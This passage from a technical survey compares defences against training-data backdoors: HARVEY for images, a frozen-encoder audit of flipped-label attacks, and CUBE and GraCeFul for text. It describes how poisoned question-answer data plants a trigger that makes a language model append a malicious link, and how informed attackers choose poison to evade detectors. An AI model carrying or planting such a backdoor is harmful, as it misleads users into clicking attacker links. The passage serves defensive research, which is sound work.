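The third stage corrects a side effect of this training. By the last round, the reference model is so biased towards the target class that it also gives a real speed-limit sign its correct label with high confidence. Most clean images of the target class therefore remain among the suspects, and a network trained without them has low accuracy. To recover many of these images, the third stage uses the first reference model, which has already learned the trigger but is less biased and so gives them a high loss. When Zhao and Wressnegger used the model from the ninth round instead, clean accuracy fell. They call this stage meta-splitting, like ASD's last stage, but it involves no trial training.

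HARVEY does not train the final network on the images that are still suspect. Training on them without labels, as ASD does, lowered the ASR slightly but took six times as long as ordinary training.

### Which numbers stay fixed

The user doesn't have to choose a threshold or guess the poison fraction, but HARVEY has other constants.

| Setting | Value | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Share suspected at first | 50% | not tested |
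| Share of suspects used in the next round | 50% | not tested |
| Smallest share kept of each class | 1% | not tested |
| Rounds | 20 | little change after about ten |
| Epochs of learning per round | 10 | with six, a slightly less precise split |
| $\gamma$ | 0.01 | stable below 0.015; at 0.02, worse splits for WaNet and the input-aware trigger |
| $\lambda$ | 0.01 | from 0.015, lower accuracy or a worse split |

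The first 50% only has to include enough poison for the reference model to learn the trigger. It is not an estimate of the poison fraction, and later rounds can correct it. The margins for $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are more worrying, because raising either by half or doubling it can cause damage, and a defender who doesn't know which samples are poisoned can't tune them directly. However, one set of values worked in all the main tests.

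### Results against ABL, DBD, D-ST and CBD

Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, the German traffic sign dataset and Tiny ImageNet. The poison fraction was 10%, except in Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, which poisoned half of the target class, or all of it on Tiny ImageNet. The networks were ResNet-18, the larger ResNet-34, and WRN-16-1, which has much less capacity. Each cell gives average clean accuracy followed by average ASR, in percent.

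| Dataset and network | No defence | HARVEY | ABL | DBD | D-ST | CBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.8 / 100 | 93.5 / 0.8 | 88.6 / 11.9 | 91.8 / 68.8 | 92.5 / 29.6 | 89.9 / 18.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-1 | 89.6 / 99.5 | 88.9 / 1.2 | 82.8 / 5.5 | 69.3 / 39.3 | 87.3 / 82.9 | 85.9 / 15.0 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 97.3 / 99.8 | 96.6 / 0.0 | 93.3 / 34.8 | 92.0 / 33.3 | 92.3 / 18.4 | 79.3 / 31.6 |
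| Traffic signs, WRN-16-1 | 96.7 / 100 | 96.8 / 0.2 | 94.1 / 7.8 | 72.9 / 21.2 | 93.5 / 33.9 | 90.8 / 23.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 57.0 / 99.9 | 57.1 / 0.1 | 47.2 / 17.0 | 51.4 / 100 | 56.1 / 20.7 | 50.9 / 3.3 |
| Tests with an ASR above 90%, out of 30 | 30 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 8 | 2 |

The first row averages the six listed attacks, because the averages printed in the paper do not match them.

HARVEY is the only one of the five that never failed. The paper claims that the ASR stays below 2% in the worst case, and this holds for all 30 of these tests, where the highest was 1.83%. The appendix tests three more networks, and on one of them, VGG11, the ASR for WaNet was 2.15%.

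The results for competing defences depend heavily on the experimental set-up. Gao and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.7% for DBD against Blend on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, while Zhao and Wressnegger measured 99.9% with 10% poison. ABL did badly in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests even though they used the best of six values of $\gamma$ for each attack.

HARVEY's recall, or TPR, averaged at least 99.3% for every combination of dataset and network, but its precision varied more. The table converts some of the reported rates into numbers of images.

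| Test | Poisoned images missed | Clean images discarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, BadNets | 0 of 5,000 | about 3,980 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Blend | 0 of 5,000 | about 2,160 | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, WaNet | 73 of 5,000 | about 2,390 | 67% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 1 of 10,000 | about 50 | 99.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Blend | 7 of 10,000 | about 1,170 | 89% |
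| Tiny ImageNet, WaNet | 52 of 10,000 | about 460 | 96% |

In Pal and colleagues' tests of their MSPC method, it discarded 7,020 clean images on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and missed 210 poisoned images on Tiny ImageNet with Blend. The comparison is only rough because the triggers and networks differed.

HARVEY's most impressive result is against BadNets on Tiny ImageNet. The target class contained about 10,000 poisoned images and only about 450 clean ones. HARVEY discarded about 50 clean images in the entire dataset, so it must have kept at least 400 of those in the target class. META-SIFT can't do this, and MSPC probably can't either.

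HARVEY's ASR of 0.00% for the clean-label attack on Tiny ImageNet is much weaker evidence. The attacker had altered all 500 images of the target class, and HARVEY removed 99% of them. The final network was trained on only about five images of the class, so it would hardly ever predict that class, with or without a trigger.

Unlearning was essential. Without it, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to between 81% and 88%, and the ASR for WaNet rose from 1.2% to 8.1%. The search for poison is fairly quick. On CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took 57 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 31 minutes for ordinary training, 36 for CBD and more than 19 hours for DBD.

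### Rare poison and an informed attacker

With 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack success rate was at most 1.6% in the four attacks tested, but clean accuracy was 1.2 to 4 points lower than with 10% poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY also removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy when less than 10% of the data was poisoned.

The loop should have a harder start when poison is very rare. If 150 of 50,000 images are poisoned, even a perfect first stage yields a suspected half that is only 0.6% poison. The reference model then begins by learning 24,850 clean images along with the trigger, and only later rounds can change that proportion.

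Zhao and Wressnegger also tested an attacker who knows how HARVEY works and tries to make it isolate clean images instead of poisoned ones. The ASR was at most 2.6%. HARVEY discarded more clean images in some of these tests. Clean accuracy was between 88% and 92%, though the attack also left less useful clean data to train on. This attacker did not try to make the poison slower to learn, which would have tested the main assumption more directly.

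### When the poison is not learned faster

The assumption can fail if the defender trains only part of a network. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied users who take a ready-made image encoder, keep it fixed and train only a small classifier on top. A whole network trained from scratch learned poisoned samples faster than clean ones. When only the classifier was trained, it learned BadNets poison at about the same pace as clean data, and Blend poison more slowly.

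This made ABL fail. None of the 5,881 traffic-sign images that ABL isolated for their low loss (15% of the dataset) was poisoned by Blend, though a random 15% would almost certainly have included some poisoned images. CBD also failed in the BadNets test, where training its first network for nine epochs cut clean accuracy from 79% to 61% and still left an ASR of 77%.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested confusion training, a detector that resembles HARVEY's second stage, but not HARVEY itself. Confusion training makes a network learn the suspect data while unlearning clean images, and treats any sample the network still predicts correctly as poison. Even with 1,000 images known to be clean, it found none of the poison from BadNets or Blend when training could change only the classifier. Many clean images still had a very low loss after unlearning.

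HARVEY could miss such poison and then reinforce the mistake. If the poisoned samples land in the high-loss half at the start, the second stage trains the reference model to get them wrong whenever it gets them right. Their loss then stays high, and later rounds keep treating them as clean. A defender who has the resources to train a full network from scratch avoids the problem that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found, even if the model they eventually deploy uses a fixed encoder.

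HARVEY, like ASD's meta-split, would probably classify most randomly mislabelled images as clean, because those images share no trigger. All six attacks in its tests put a trigger in the training images.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues look for clean samples first, whereas HARVEY looks for poison. They argue that poison takes too many forms to characterise, while a few clean samples are easy to find. Their method, T-Core, groups each class's features at several layers and keeps the samples that are in the largest group and have the same neighbours at every layer. To expand this seed set, it trains a model to unlearn the set while learning the rest of the data, then adds the samples with the highest loss. T-Core avoids the assumption about learning speed, but it needs most of each class to be clean, and HARVEY worked without this condition on Tiny ImageNet.

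### When there is no poison

On an unpoisoned dataset, HARVEY's first stage still marks half of the images as suspect, and the reference model has no trigger to learn. When Zhao and Wressnegger tested this case on all three datasets, clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 93.8% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and by at most 1.3 points elsewhere. Losing a whole class would have lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points, so evidently either the third stage returns most of the images that the second wrongly flags, or the second flags few.

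The paper reports only the accuracy, not how many images HARVEY discarded. Running HARVEY as a precaution does little harm, but a defender can't tell from a list of suspects alone whether anyone attacked the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, 44% of the images on that list were clean.

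## Auditing flipped labels with a frozen image encoder

HARVEY and most of the other detectors look for something that the poisoned samples share, usually a trigger, but a label-only attack leaves no trigger in the training images. Dey and Islam studied how to find the wrong labels left by one such attack, FLIP, by Jha and colleagues. Their defender has no trusted samples and doesn't know how many labels are wrong, but can download a public image encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of features. The encoder is frozen, meaning the defender doesn't train it further, so the suspect labels can't influence its features. The method assumes that the encoder gives images of the same class similar features.

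### Wrong labels that plant a backdoor

FLIP picks the labels to change so that training on them affects a network in nearly the same way as training on triggered images would. Changing 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels this way gave an almost perfect ASR, but when Jha and colleagues relabelled 1,000 randomly chosen images of one class, the ASR was 16%. They needed 5,000 random flips to reach 95%, and clean accuracy then dropped to 83%. With FLIP's selection, the ASR was 12% at 150 flips, 55% at 300 and 87% at 500, so a defender who misses a few hundred flips may still end up with a working backdoor.

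Dey and Islam's attacker flips 1,500 labels, 3% of the dataset, to make the trained network classify trucks as deer when the trigger, a faint wave pattern, covers the whole image. The network misclassified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, while clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. Three other attacks aim to have dogs classified as cats, cats as dogs, and cars as trucks. In the truck-to-deer attack, only 1,209 of the 1,500 new labels are "deer", so a detector that looks for poison in only one class would miss almost a fifth of it.

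Published results differ on how well FLIP works on a network that the attacker didn't plan for. Jha and colleagues designed 1,500 flips on ResNet-32 and got an ASR of 98% on the similar ResNet-18, 63% on VGG-19 and 40% on a large pretrained network with only its last layer retrained. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports that FLIP, also with 3% of labels flipped, worked only on networks similar to the attacker's. That test put the trigger on images of every class, which makes the attack harder. Dey and Islam give the attacker the right architecture, so they test their defence against FLIP at its strongest in this respect.

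### Two scores for doubtful labels

The neighbour score checks whether an image's label agrees with the labels of the images most similar to it. Let $f_i$ be the features of image $i$, scaled to length 1, and $\mathcal N_k(i)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space. The score is the share of neighbours with a different label:

$$d_i=\frac1k\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_k(i)}\mathbb 1\{y_j\neq y_i\}.$$

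The prototype score compares the image with class averages instead. If $\mu_c$ is the average of the features of all images labelled $c$, again scaled to length 1, the score is

$$p_i=\max_c\,(f_i\cdot\mu_c)-f_i\cdot\mu_{y_i}.$$

It measures how much better the image fits another class than its labeled class, and is zero if the labeled class fits best.

Suppose a worker labels an ordinary stop sign "speed limit". The encoder places it among other stop signs. If 18 of its 20 nearest neighbours have the label "stop", its neighbour score is 0.9. If its similarity is 0.8 to the average stop sign and 0.5 to the average speed-limit sign, its prototype score is 0.3. Each score is high for its type, but the two are on different scales, which affects the choice of threshold.

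The defender has to calculate the averages from the suspect labels. In the dog-to-cat attack, nearly a quarter of the images labelled "cat" are flipped, and they pull the cat average towards the dogs. Dey and Islam therefore also use a trimmed version, which drops the 20% of images in each class furthest from the class average and then recalculates the average.

### The same test on different features

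To test how much the features matter, Dey and Islam kept the labels and the scores fixed and changed only the network that supplied the features. On the dog-to-cat attack, the neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.546 with features from the network trained on the poisoned labels, barely better than guessing. The AUROC rose to 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public encoder trained on web images without labels, and to 0.995 with features from a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels.

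The poisoned network does badly because it has learned the labels the defender wants to check. To fit a dog image relabelled "cat", it moves the image's features towards those of cats. The image's neighbours then also have the label "cat", so the test finds no disagreement. Jha and colleagues had already observed flipped images merging with the target class in this way.

The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against TPR. AUPRC depends more on the most suspicious samples than AUROC does. Random guessing would score about 0.03 here, the poison fraction. Each cell gives the truck-to-deer result first and the dog-to-cat result second.

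| Features from | Neighbour score | Trimmed prototype score |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| DINOv2, 22 million parameters | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.98 / 0.73 |
| DINOv2, 87 million parameters | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.87 |
| Network trained on the correct labels | 0.97 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The last row is a control, since a defender with correct labels would have nothing to audit. Dey and Islam use it to show that ordinary supervised features work well enough for this task unless the network is trained on poisoned labels. The control somewhat favors supervised features, because the network was trained on the true label of every image it checked and may have memorized those labels. A network trained on correct labels for other images would have been a fairer test. The comparison between the poisoned network and DINOv2 avoids this problem because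 neither learned the correct labels of the flipped images.

Dey and Islam conclude that the result depends on the features and not on the scoring statistic. Their AUROC results support this, but their AUPRC results don't. On truck-to-deer, switching the neighbour score to DINOv2 features raised AUPRC by 0.35, and then replacing the neighbour score with the trimmed prototype score raised AUPRC by another 0.37. By this measure, the choice of score matters about as much as the choice of features.

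The frozen encoder also doesn't help every detector. Activation clustering, which ignores labels within a class, had an AUROC of 0.903 inside the "cat" class with the poisoned network's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's. The poisoned network has learned to treat the flipped dogs differently from real cats, and clustering looks for that difference. Dey and Islam say that the clusters found with DINOv2 reveal nothing about the poison. However, reversing the ranking would raise the AUROC from 0.122 to 0.878, though a defender has no way to know that it should be reversed.

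An alternative that needs less compute is to train on the poisoned labels and look for samples with a high loss. To catch 90% of the flipped labels, this rule would delete 14,382 clean images on truck-to-deer and 29,393 on dog-to-cat. The trimmed prototype score would delete 69 clean images on truck-to-deer and 2,082 on dog-to-cat.

### Fixed, automatic and trusted-sample thresholds

Those figures assume a threshold chosen by someone who knows which labels were flipped. A defender doesn't know this, so Dey and Islam tried two rules that don't use this knowledge. The first flags every image that scores above 0.5. With the neighbour score, this rule flags an image when most of its neighbours disagree with its label, which makes it a majority vote, like the zero threshold in MSPC. A cutoff of 0.5 has no such meaning for the prototype score.

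The other is Otsu's method, which engineers normally use to separate the foreground of a picture from its background. It looks only at the histogram of scores. For each possible threshold, let $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ be the shares of images below and above it, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the average scores of the two groups. The method picks the threshold with the largest value of

$$\omega_0\,\omega_1\,(m_1-m_0)^2.$$

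The last factor is larger when the groups are further apart, and $\omega_0\omega_1$ is larger when they are closer in size. Favouring groups of similar size is a drawback when poison is rare. Suppose 90 of 100 images score 0, seven unusual clean ones score 0.4 and three flipped ones score 0.9. With a threshold that isolates the three flipped images, the product is 0.022, but with one that also includes the seven clean images, it is 0.027, so Otsu's method flags all ten. If the seven scored only 0.1, the products would be 0.023 and 0.010, and the method would flag only the flipped images.

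For comparison, Dey and Islam also gave the defender 1,000 trusted images and set the threshold so that 5% or 2% of clean images should exceed it. The table converts their rates into counts out of 1,500 flipped and 48,500 clean images. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, so it is high only if both are. The prototype score here is untrimmed.

| Score and rule | Truck-to-deer: flips found | Clean images flagged | F1 | Dog-to-cat: flips found | Clean images flagged | F1 |
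|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, fixed at 0.5 | 1,370 | 1,611 | 0.611 | 1,016 | 1,712 | 0.481 |
| Neighbour, Otsu | 1,487 | 4,259 | 0.410 | 1,436 | 4,481 | 0.387 |
| Neighbour, trusted, 5% | 1,403 | 1,964 | 0.576 | 1,229 | 2,510 | 0.469 |
| Neighbour, trusted, 2% | 1,125 | 867 | 0.644 | 582 | 910 | 0.389 |
| Prototype, fixed at 0.5 | 61 | 0 | 0.078 | 3 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Prototype, Otsu | 1,325 | 80 | 0.912 | 1,062 | 568 | 0.679 |
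| Prototype, trusted, 5% | 1,490 | 2,171 | 0.577 | 1,383 | 2,224 | 0.542 |
| Prototype, trusted, 2% | 1,478 | 979 | 0.747 | 1,116 | 722 | 0.669 |

No threshold rule works well with both scores. The fixed threshold works tolerably with the neighbour score but finds almost nothing with the prototype score, because few images fit another class better by as much as 0.5. Otsu's method works well with the prototype score but poorly with the neighbour score. About 92% of the prototype scores are exactly zero, so few clean images have intermediate scores. The neighbour score probably gives many more clean images intermediate scores, like the seven in the example, so Otsu's threshold ends up too low.

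With the prototype score, Otsu's method has a higher F1 than either rule based on 1,000 trusted images. This is encouraging for a defender without clean data, but F1 is a poor guide to safety here. On truck-to-deer, Otsu's threshold leaves 175 flips in the dataset. The 5% rule leaves about ten, but its F1 is much lower because it deletes about 2,100 more clean images. In Jha and colleagues' tests, 150 well-chosen flips were enough for an ASR of 12%. Dey and Islam didn't retrain a network after filtering with Otsu's threshold, so we don't know whether the remaining 175 flips would matter.

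Deleting those extra clean images may do little harm. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), which looks for poisoned image-caption pairs, reports that a slightly higher FPR did not reduce performance on clean data after retraining.

Dey and Islam also don't report what their audit would delete from an unpoisoned dataset. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, recommends always measuring a defence's effect without a backdoor present. Otsu's method splits any set of scores that aren't all equal, so it would always delete something. The fixed rule could delete nothing, but it flagged more than 3% of the clean images in both attacks, and many of those images would probably score above 0.5 without an attack too.

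The neighbour score also needs a value for $k$, which Dey and Islam set to 20. They tried three ways of choosing it from the scores alone, and none was reliable for both pairs of classes. One picked the $k$ whose histogram Otsu's method could separate best, which was always $k=1$. With a single neighbour, every score is either 0 or 1, so the histogram splits perfectly wherever the poison is. The prototype score has no $k$, but its trimmed version depends on the 20% share, which was the first value Dey and Islam tried.

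### Retraining, and what SPECTRE costs

SPECTRE is the natural comparison because Jha and colleagues found that it stopped FLIP. With 1,500 flipped labels and the wave trigger, the attack success rate was 1.7% after SPECTRE, compared with 79% after spectral signatures and 86% after activation clustering. Dey and Islam reproduced the SPECTRE result fairly closely and then counted how many images it deleted.

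Their own audit combines the two scores. It uses the neighbour score with the fixed threshold to decide how many images to delete, and the trimmed prototype score to decide which ones. After each defence, they trained a new network on the remaining data, three times per test.

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck-to-deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
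| Truck-to-deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 0.97% |
| Truck-to-deer, frozen-encoder audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.20% |
| Dog-to-cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog-to-cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog-to-cat, frozen-encoder audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

In both cases, the audit gives a more accurate and safer model while deleting less than a third as many images. On truck-to-deer, the ASR is about as low as in a network trained on correct labels. On dog-to-cat, a clean network would misclassify 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats, so the attack accounts for roughly 18 points of the remaining 24.3%.

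However, the 10,000 deletions probably overstate how much data SPECTRE has to discard. Dey and Islam had it remove the most suspicious 20% of every class. The original SPECTRE identifies the attacked class and deletes images only from that class, so it can leave most classes alone if that step also works on FLIP. When Dey and Islam told SPECTRE the target class in the dog-to-cat attack, it could find 82.8% of the flips while deleting 1,739 clean images. Their trimmed prototype score could find 90% while deleting 2,082. They acknowledge that the two methods are roughly competitive in that case, but say that no defender knows the target class.

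The audit's advantage in computing time is clearer. SPECTRE requires two training runs, one on the poisoned data to score the samples and another on the samples left after removal. DINOv2 processed all 50,000 images in under five minutes, compared with 56 minutes for a training run, and scoring them took less than a second. The audit and retraining together took as long as 1.08 training runs.

The two cat-dog attacks and the car-truck attack each had an ASR of about 24% after the audit. Dey and Islam attribute this to the overlap between the classes in DINOv2's features. For each pair of classes, they counted the images that could take the other label without raising the neighbour score above 0.5, such as a dog whose neighbours are mostly cats. They found 265 dogs that could be labelled as cats, 82 cats as dogs, 72 cars as trucks and no trucks as deer.

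This count separates the one complete success from the three partial ones but doesn't predict how well the audit will do in each of those three. It is also zero for 29 of the 90 possible pairs of classes, and Dey and Islam tested only one of those 29. A defender can't use the count to forecast the audit's success, because calculating it requires the correct labels.

### Better detection scores, less safe models

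To test whether detection scores predict safety, Dey and Islam deleted the same number of images with each method and compared the retrained networks. The table includes Confident Learning and a continuous version of the neighbour score, which uses the similarity of the neighbours instead of counting them.

| Method | Truck-to-deer: AUPRC | ASR | Dog-to-cat: AUROC | AUPRC | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
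| Neighbour | 0.614 | 8.6% | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour, continuous | 0.630 | 11.4% | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Prototype | 0.968 | 0.4% | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Prototype, trimmed | 0.976 | 0.2% | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.584 | 51.3% | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

On dog-to-cat, the continuous neighbour score has the highest AUROC, but the network trained on the images it kept has more than twice the ASR of either prototype version. A defender who chose by AUROC would have picked one of the less safe methods. AUROC compares all poisoned samples with all clean ones, while a deletion rule uses only the top of the ranking. A score could place 2,728 clean images above every flipped one, rank everything else perfectly and still have an AUROC of 0.944, yet deleting its top 2,728 images would remove no poison.

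AUPRC does better, since it ranks both prototype versions above the others, but it isn't reliable either. On truck-to-deer, the neighbour score and Confident Learning have nearly the same AUPRC (0.614 and 0.584), but the ASR is 8.6% with the neighbour score and 51.3% with Confident Learning. The ASR probably depends on how many flips remain after the deletion and how much each of them contributes to the backdoor. The neighbour score left about 130 flips on truck-to-deer, and its ASR is close to what Jha and colleagues measured for an attack with 150. They also found that some flips contribute much more than others, which no detection score takes into account.

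The smaller reversals in the table are weaker evidence. Trimming raised the prototype score's AUPRC on dog-to-cat from 0.673 to 0.727 and the ASR from 23.0% to 25.7%. But repeated runs of the trimmed version varied by about 2.5 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* prefers AUROC because it is difficult in practice to set a threshold that achieves a given TPR. That is a good reason not to compare detectors at a TPR no defender could choose, but AUROC doesn't measure safety. Retraining a network on data filtered at the threshold a defender would use avoids both problems.

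In one test, an attacker who knew the audit chose dog-to-cat flips with low prototype scores. The prototype score found only 1.4% of these flips, while the neighbour score found 58.5%.

Dey and Islam also argue that catching more poison eventually stops helping. In another test with that attacker, they used each score to delete 5% of the data. This removed 45.0% of the flips with the neighbour score and 28.4% with the prototype score, but the ASRs after retraining were 22.2% and 24.2%, too close to tell apart with three runs each. This is thin evidence for a general limit, because avoiding detection had already weakened the attack so much that deletion lowered the ASR by only four or five points. Both scores also left more than half of the flips in the dataset, so the test doesn't show what happens when nearly all of them are removed.

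### What the encoder has to know

All of these results come from CIFAR-10, with one network architecture, one attack and one number of flipped labels. Dey and Islam also tested a small patch as the trigger, but they draw no conclusions from it because its attack success rate was only 32% in their version of the attack, compared with 99.9% in Jha and colleagues' version.

The audit might also work against ordinary backdoors that change the label, since the encoder should still represent a stop sign with a small sticker as a stop sign. Dey and Islam didn't test this. Both scores would probably miss a clean-label attack, because its labels match what the images show.

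CIFAR-10 is a favourable dataset for this method because comparing neighbours in DINOv2's features classifies its images with 96.3% accuracy, without further training of the encoder. Dey and Islam consider this reliance on the encoder their main limitation, since one trained on web photographs may not group medical scans or satellite images by class. An image's neighbours would then be poor evidence of whether its label is right, and the audit could delete rare but correctly labelled cases.

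The defender also has to trust whoever trained the encoder. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which proposes a detector for backdoored image encoders, points out that training on internet-scale data gives attackers more opportunities to poison the encoder. Freezing the encoder keeps the suspect labels from affecting its features, but can't remove a backdoor it already has.

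## Language-model training data: clustering without a preset threshold

Most detectors built for images don't carry over to text. Some scale pixel brightness, which has no equivalent in words. A language model may also write free text instead of choosing a class, so there may be no target class to look for or label to audit. Two text detectors, CUBE (2022) and GraCeFul (2024), group the training samples by features from a language model and delete everything outside the largest group. They need no clean reference data or user-set threshold, but they assume that the poisoned samples form a smaller group than the clean ones.

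### Words, sentences, syntax and style

*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) shows how varied triggers can be with a review of a film set "in a future ravaged by dragons". One attack inserts a meaningless word such as "mn", and another inserts the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". Two others rewrite the whole review, one using a fixed sentence structure and the other in the style of the Bible, where the film's setting becomes "a time to come, wherein dragons are". A trigger could also be a topic, such as any question about a certain company, with no unusual wording.

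Inserted words are the easiest to find. ONION, a detector from 2021, deletes one word at a time and treats the word as suspicious if the text's perplexity drops. Perplexity is high when a language model gives the text a low probability. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) runs ONION with a threshold of zero, so the user doesn't have to set one. In Cui and colleagues' tests on film reviews, ONION cut the ASR of the rare-word attack from 100% to 30%. It didn't reduce the ASR of the syntax and style attacks, where no single word is the trigger. Adding a sentence lowered the average perplexity of the reviews, so it can make a text look more ordinary.

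### CUBE: looking for crowded regions

Cui and colleagues propose CUBE, which works in four steps:

1. It trains a language model, RoBERTa-base, as a classifier on the whole suspect dataset.
2. It takes the features from the model's last layer and compresses them to ten dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
3. It clusters the texts with HDBSCAN.
4. It keeps only the largest cluster for each label and deletes all other texts.

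Like activation clustering, CUBE relies on latent separability, but it doesn't force every class into two clusters. Its density clustering method, HDBSCAN, treats a cluster as a crowded region surrounded by emptier space. It finds the number of clusters itself and leaves isolated points unassigned. The user still has to set the smallest group that counts as a cluster and the number of neighbours for UMAP.

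The table shows tests with 10% poison. Each cell gives the ASR in percent without a defence, after CUBE, and after a perfect filter that removes exactly the poisoned texts.

| Trigger | Film reviews (SST-2) | Abusive posts (HSOL) | News topics (AG's News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 / 15.9 / 12.3 | 99.8 / 100 / 7.8 | 100 / 0.7 / 0.9 |
| Added sentence | 100 / 24.0 / 15.4 | 100 / 5.0 / 8.0 | 100 / 0.6 / 0.5 |
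| Syntax | 86.1 / 45.6 / 32.5 | 98.2 / 10.5 / 7.7 | 98.1 / 5.7 / 5.0 |
| Style | 77.3 / 22.4 / 29.0 | 70.4 / 5.9 / 3.8 | 82.2 / 4.7 / 5.0 |

The attack success rate (ASR) on film reviews stays well above zero even with a perfect filter, because adding a trigger can change the prediction of a model without a backdoor. CUBE comes close to the perfect filter in most tests, including those with syntax and style triggers. Cui and colleagues chose RoBERTa-base partly to handle these two trigger types, but a defender would have to choose a model without seeing the trigger.

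CUBE failed completely against rare words in the abusive posts, and Cui and colleagues don't explain why. HDBSCAN may have put the poisoned posts in the same cluster as the clean ones. Or it may have split the clean posts into so many clusters that the poisoned cluster was the largest, in which case CUBE would have kept the poisoned posts and deleted clean ones.

On unpoisoned data, CUBE lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points. The drop was larger on the news texts with syntax and style triggers, where accuracy was more than 3.5 points below that of the perfect filter.

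### Hierarchical clustering with five points

GraCeFul uses agglomerative hierarchical clustering, which starts with every sample in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. One common measure of closeness is the average distance between the members of one group and the members of the other.

Suppose that five samples lie on a line at 0, 1, 3, 10 and 12, and that the last two are poisoned.

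| Step | Groups merged | Average distance | Groups left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 with 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 with 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | {0, 1} with 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | {0, 1, 3} with {10, 12} | 9.7 | 1 |

The user can stop the merging at a chosen distance, which is a threshold, or at a chosen number of groups. GraCeFul stops at two groups. In this example, the groups are {0, 1, 3} and {10, 12}, and deleting the smaller one removes exactly the poisoned samples.

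The hierarchy in hierarchical clustering is the order of the merges. Despite the similar name, the method has little in common with hierarchical splitting, the bi-level method of Pal and colleagues. Hierarchical clustering has no inner problem that fits a mask or a model to the suspected samples, and it never undoes a bad merge, whereas Pal and colleagues' method reassigns every sample in each round.

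### GraCeFul: clustering gradients

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, consider a defender who downloads a set of questions and answers to fine-tune a language model. GraCeFul filters this set before any fine-tuning takes place:

1. For each example, it calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's final matrix, which turns features into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary.
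2. It applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the gradient as a sum of waves, and keeps the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, or 1/64 of the numbers.
3. It compresses these to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance.
4. It merges the examples into two groups by the angle between their features and deletes the smaller group.

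Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on four question-answering datasets at a 10% poisoning rate. The triggers were rare words, an added sentence, or two ordinary words in different parts of the input. In every attack, the poisoned answer was the correct answer followed by an invitation to click on a malicious link. The table compares GraCeFul with CUBE on the added-sentence attack, using Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. The counts are calculated from the reported recall (TPR) and F1.

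| Dataset | Poisoned examples | CUBE: found | Clean deleted | Accuracy | GraCeFul: found | Clean deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 340 | 340 | about 670 | 38.9% | 303 | 0 | 46.1% |
| FreebaseQA | 500 | 500 | about 1,580 | 59.6% | 500 | 0 | 63.2% |
| NQ | 500 | 500 | about 2,950 | 65.1% | 498 | 0 | 75.0% |
| CoQA | 500 | 500 | about 1,980 | 69.1% | 499 | 0 | 71.5% |

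CUBE and GraCeFul both brought the ASR to 0%, but CUBE deleted up to two-thirds of the clean examples. GraCeFul's reported rates imply that it deleted none in its 24 tests, which covered three attacks, four datasets and two models. GraCeFul was also faster, taking 40 minutes to filter CoQA, compared with 114 for CUBE. Ordinary fine-tuning on CoQA took 252 minutes.

On WebQA, GraCeFul missed 37 to 43 poisoned examples, but the ASR was still zero. A few dozen may be too few to plant this backdoor, which would fit the finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. Wu and colleagues count only exact matches with the attacker's text, so they describe their ASR as a lower bound.

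The reported accuracy on NQ is sometimes higher with GraCeFul than without a defence, but this appears to result from a copying error. NQ has 2,000 test questions, so accuracy must be a multiple of 0.05%. The two undefended scores that are lower than GraCeFul's, 72.29% and 72.09%, are therefore impossible on NQ, but they match CoQA's scores for the same attacks.

### What GraCeFul's gradients contain

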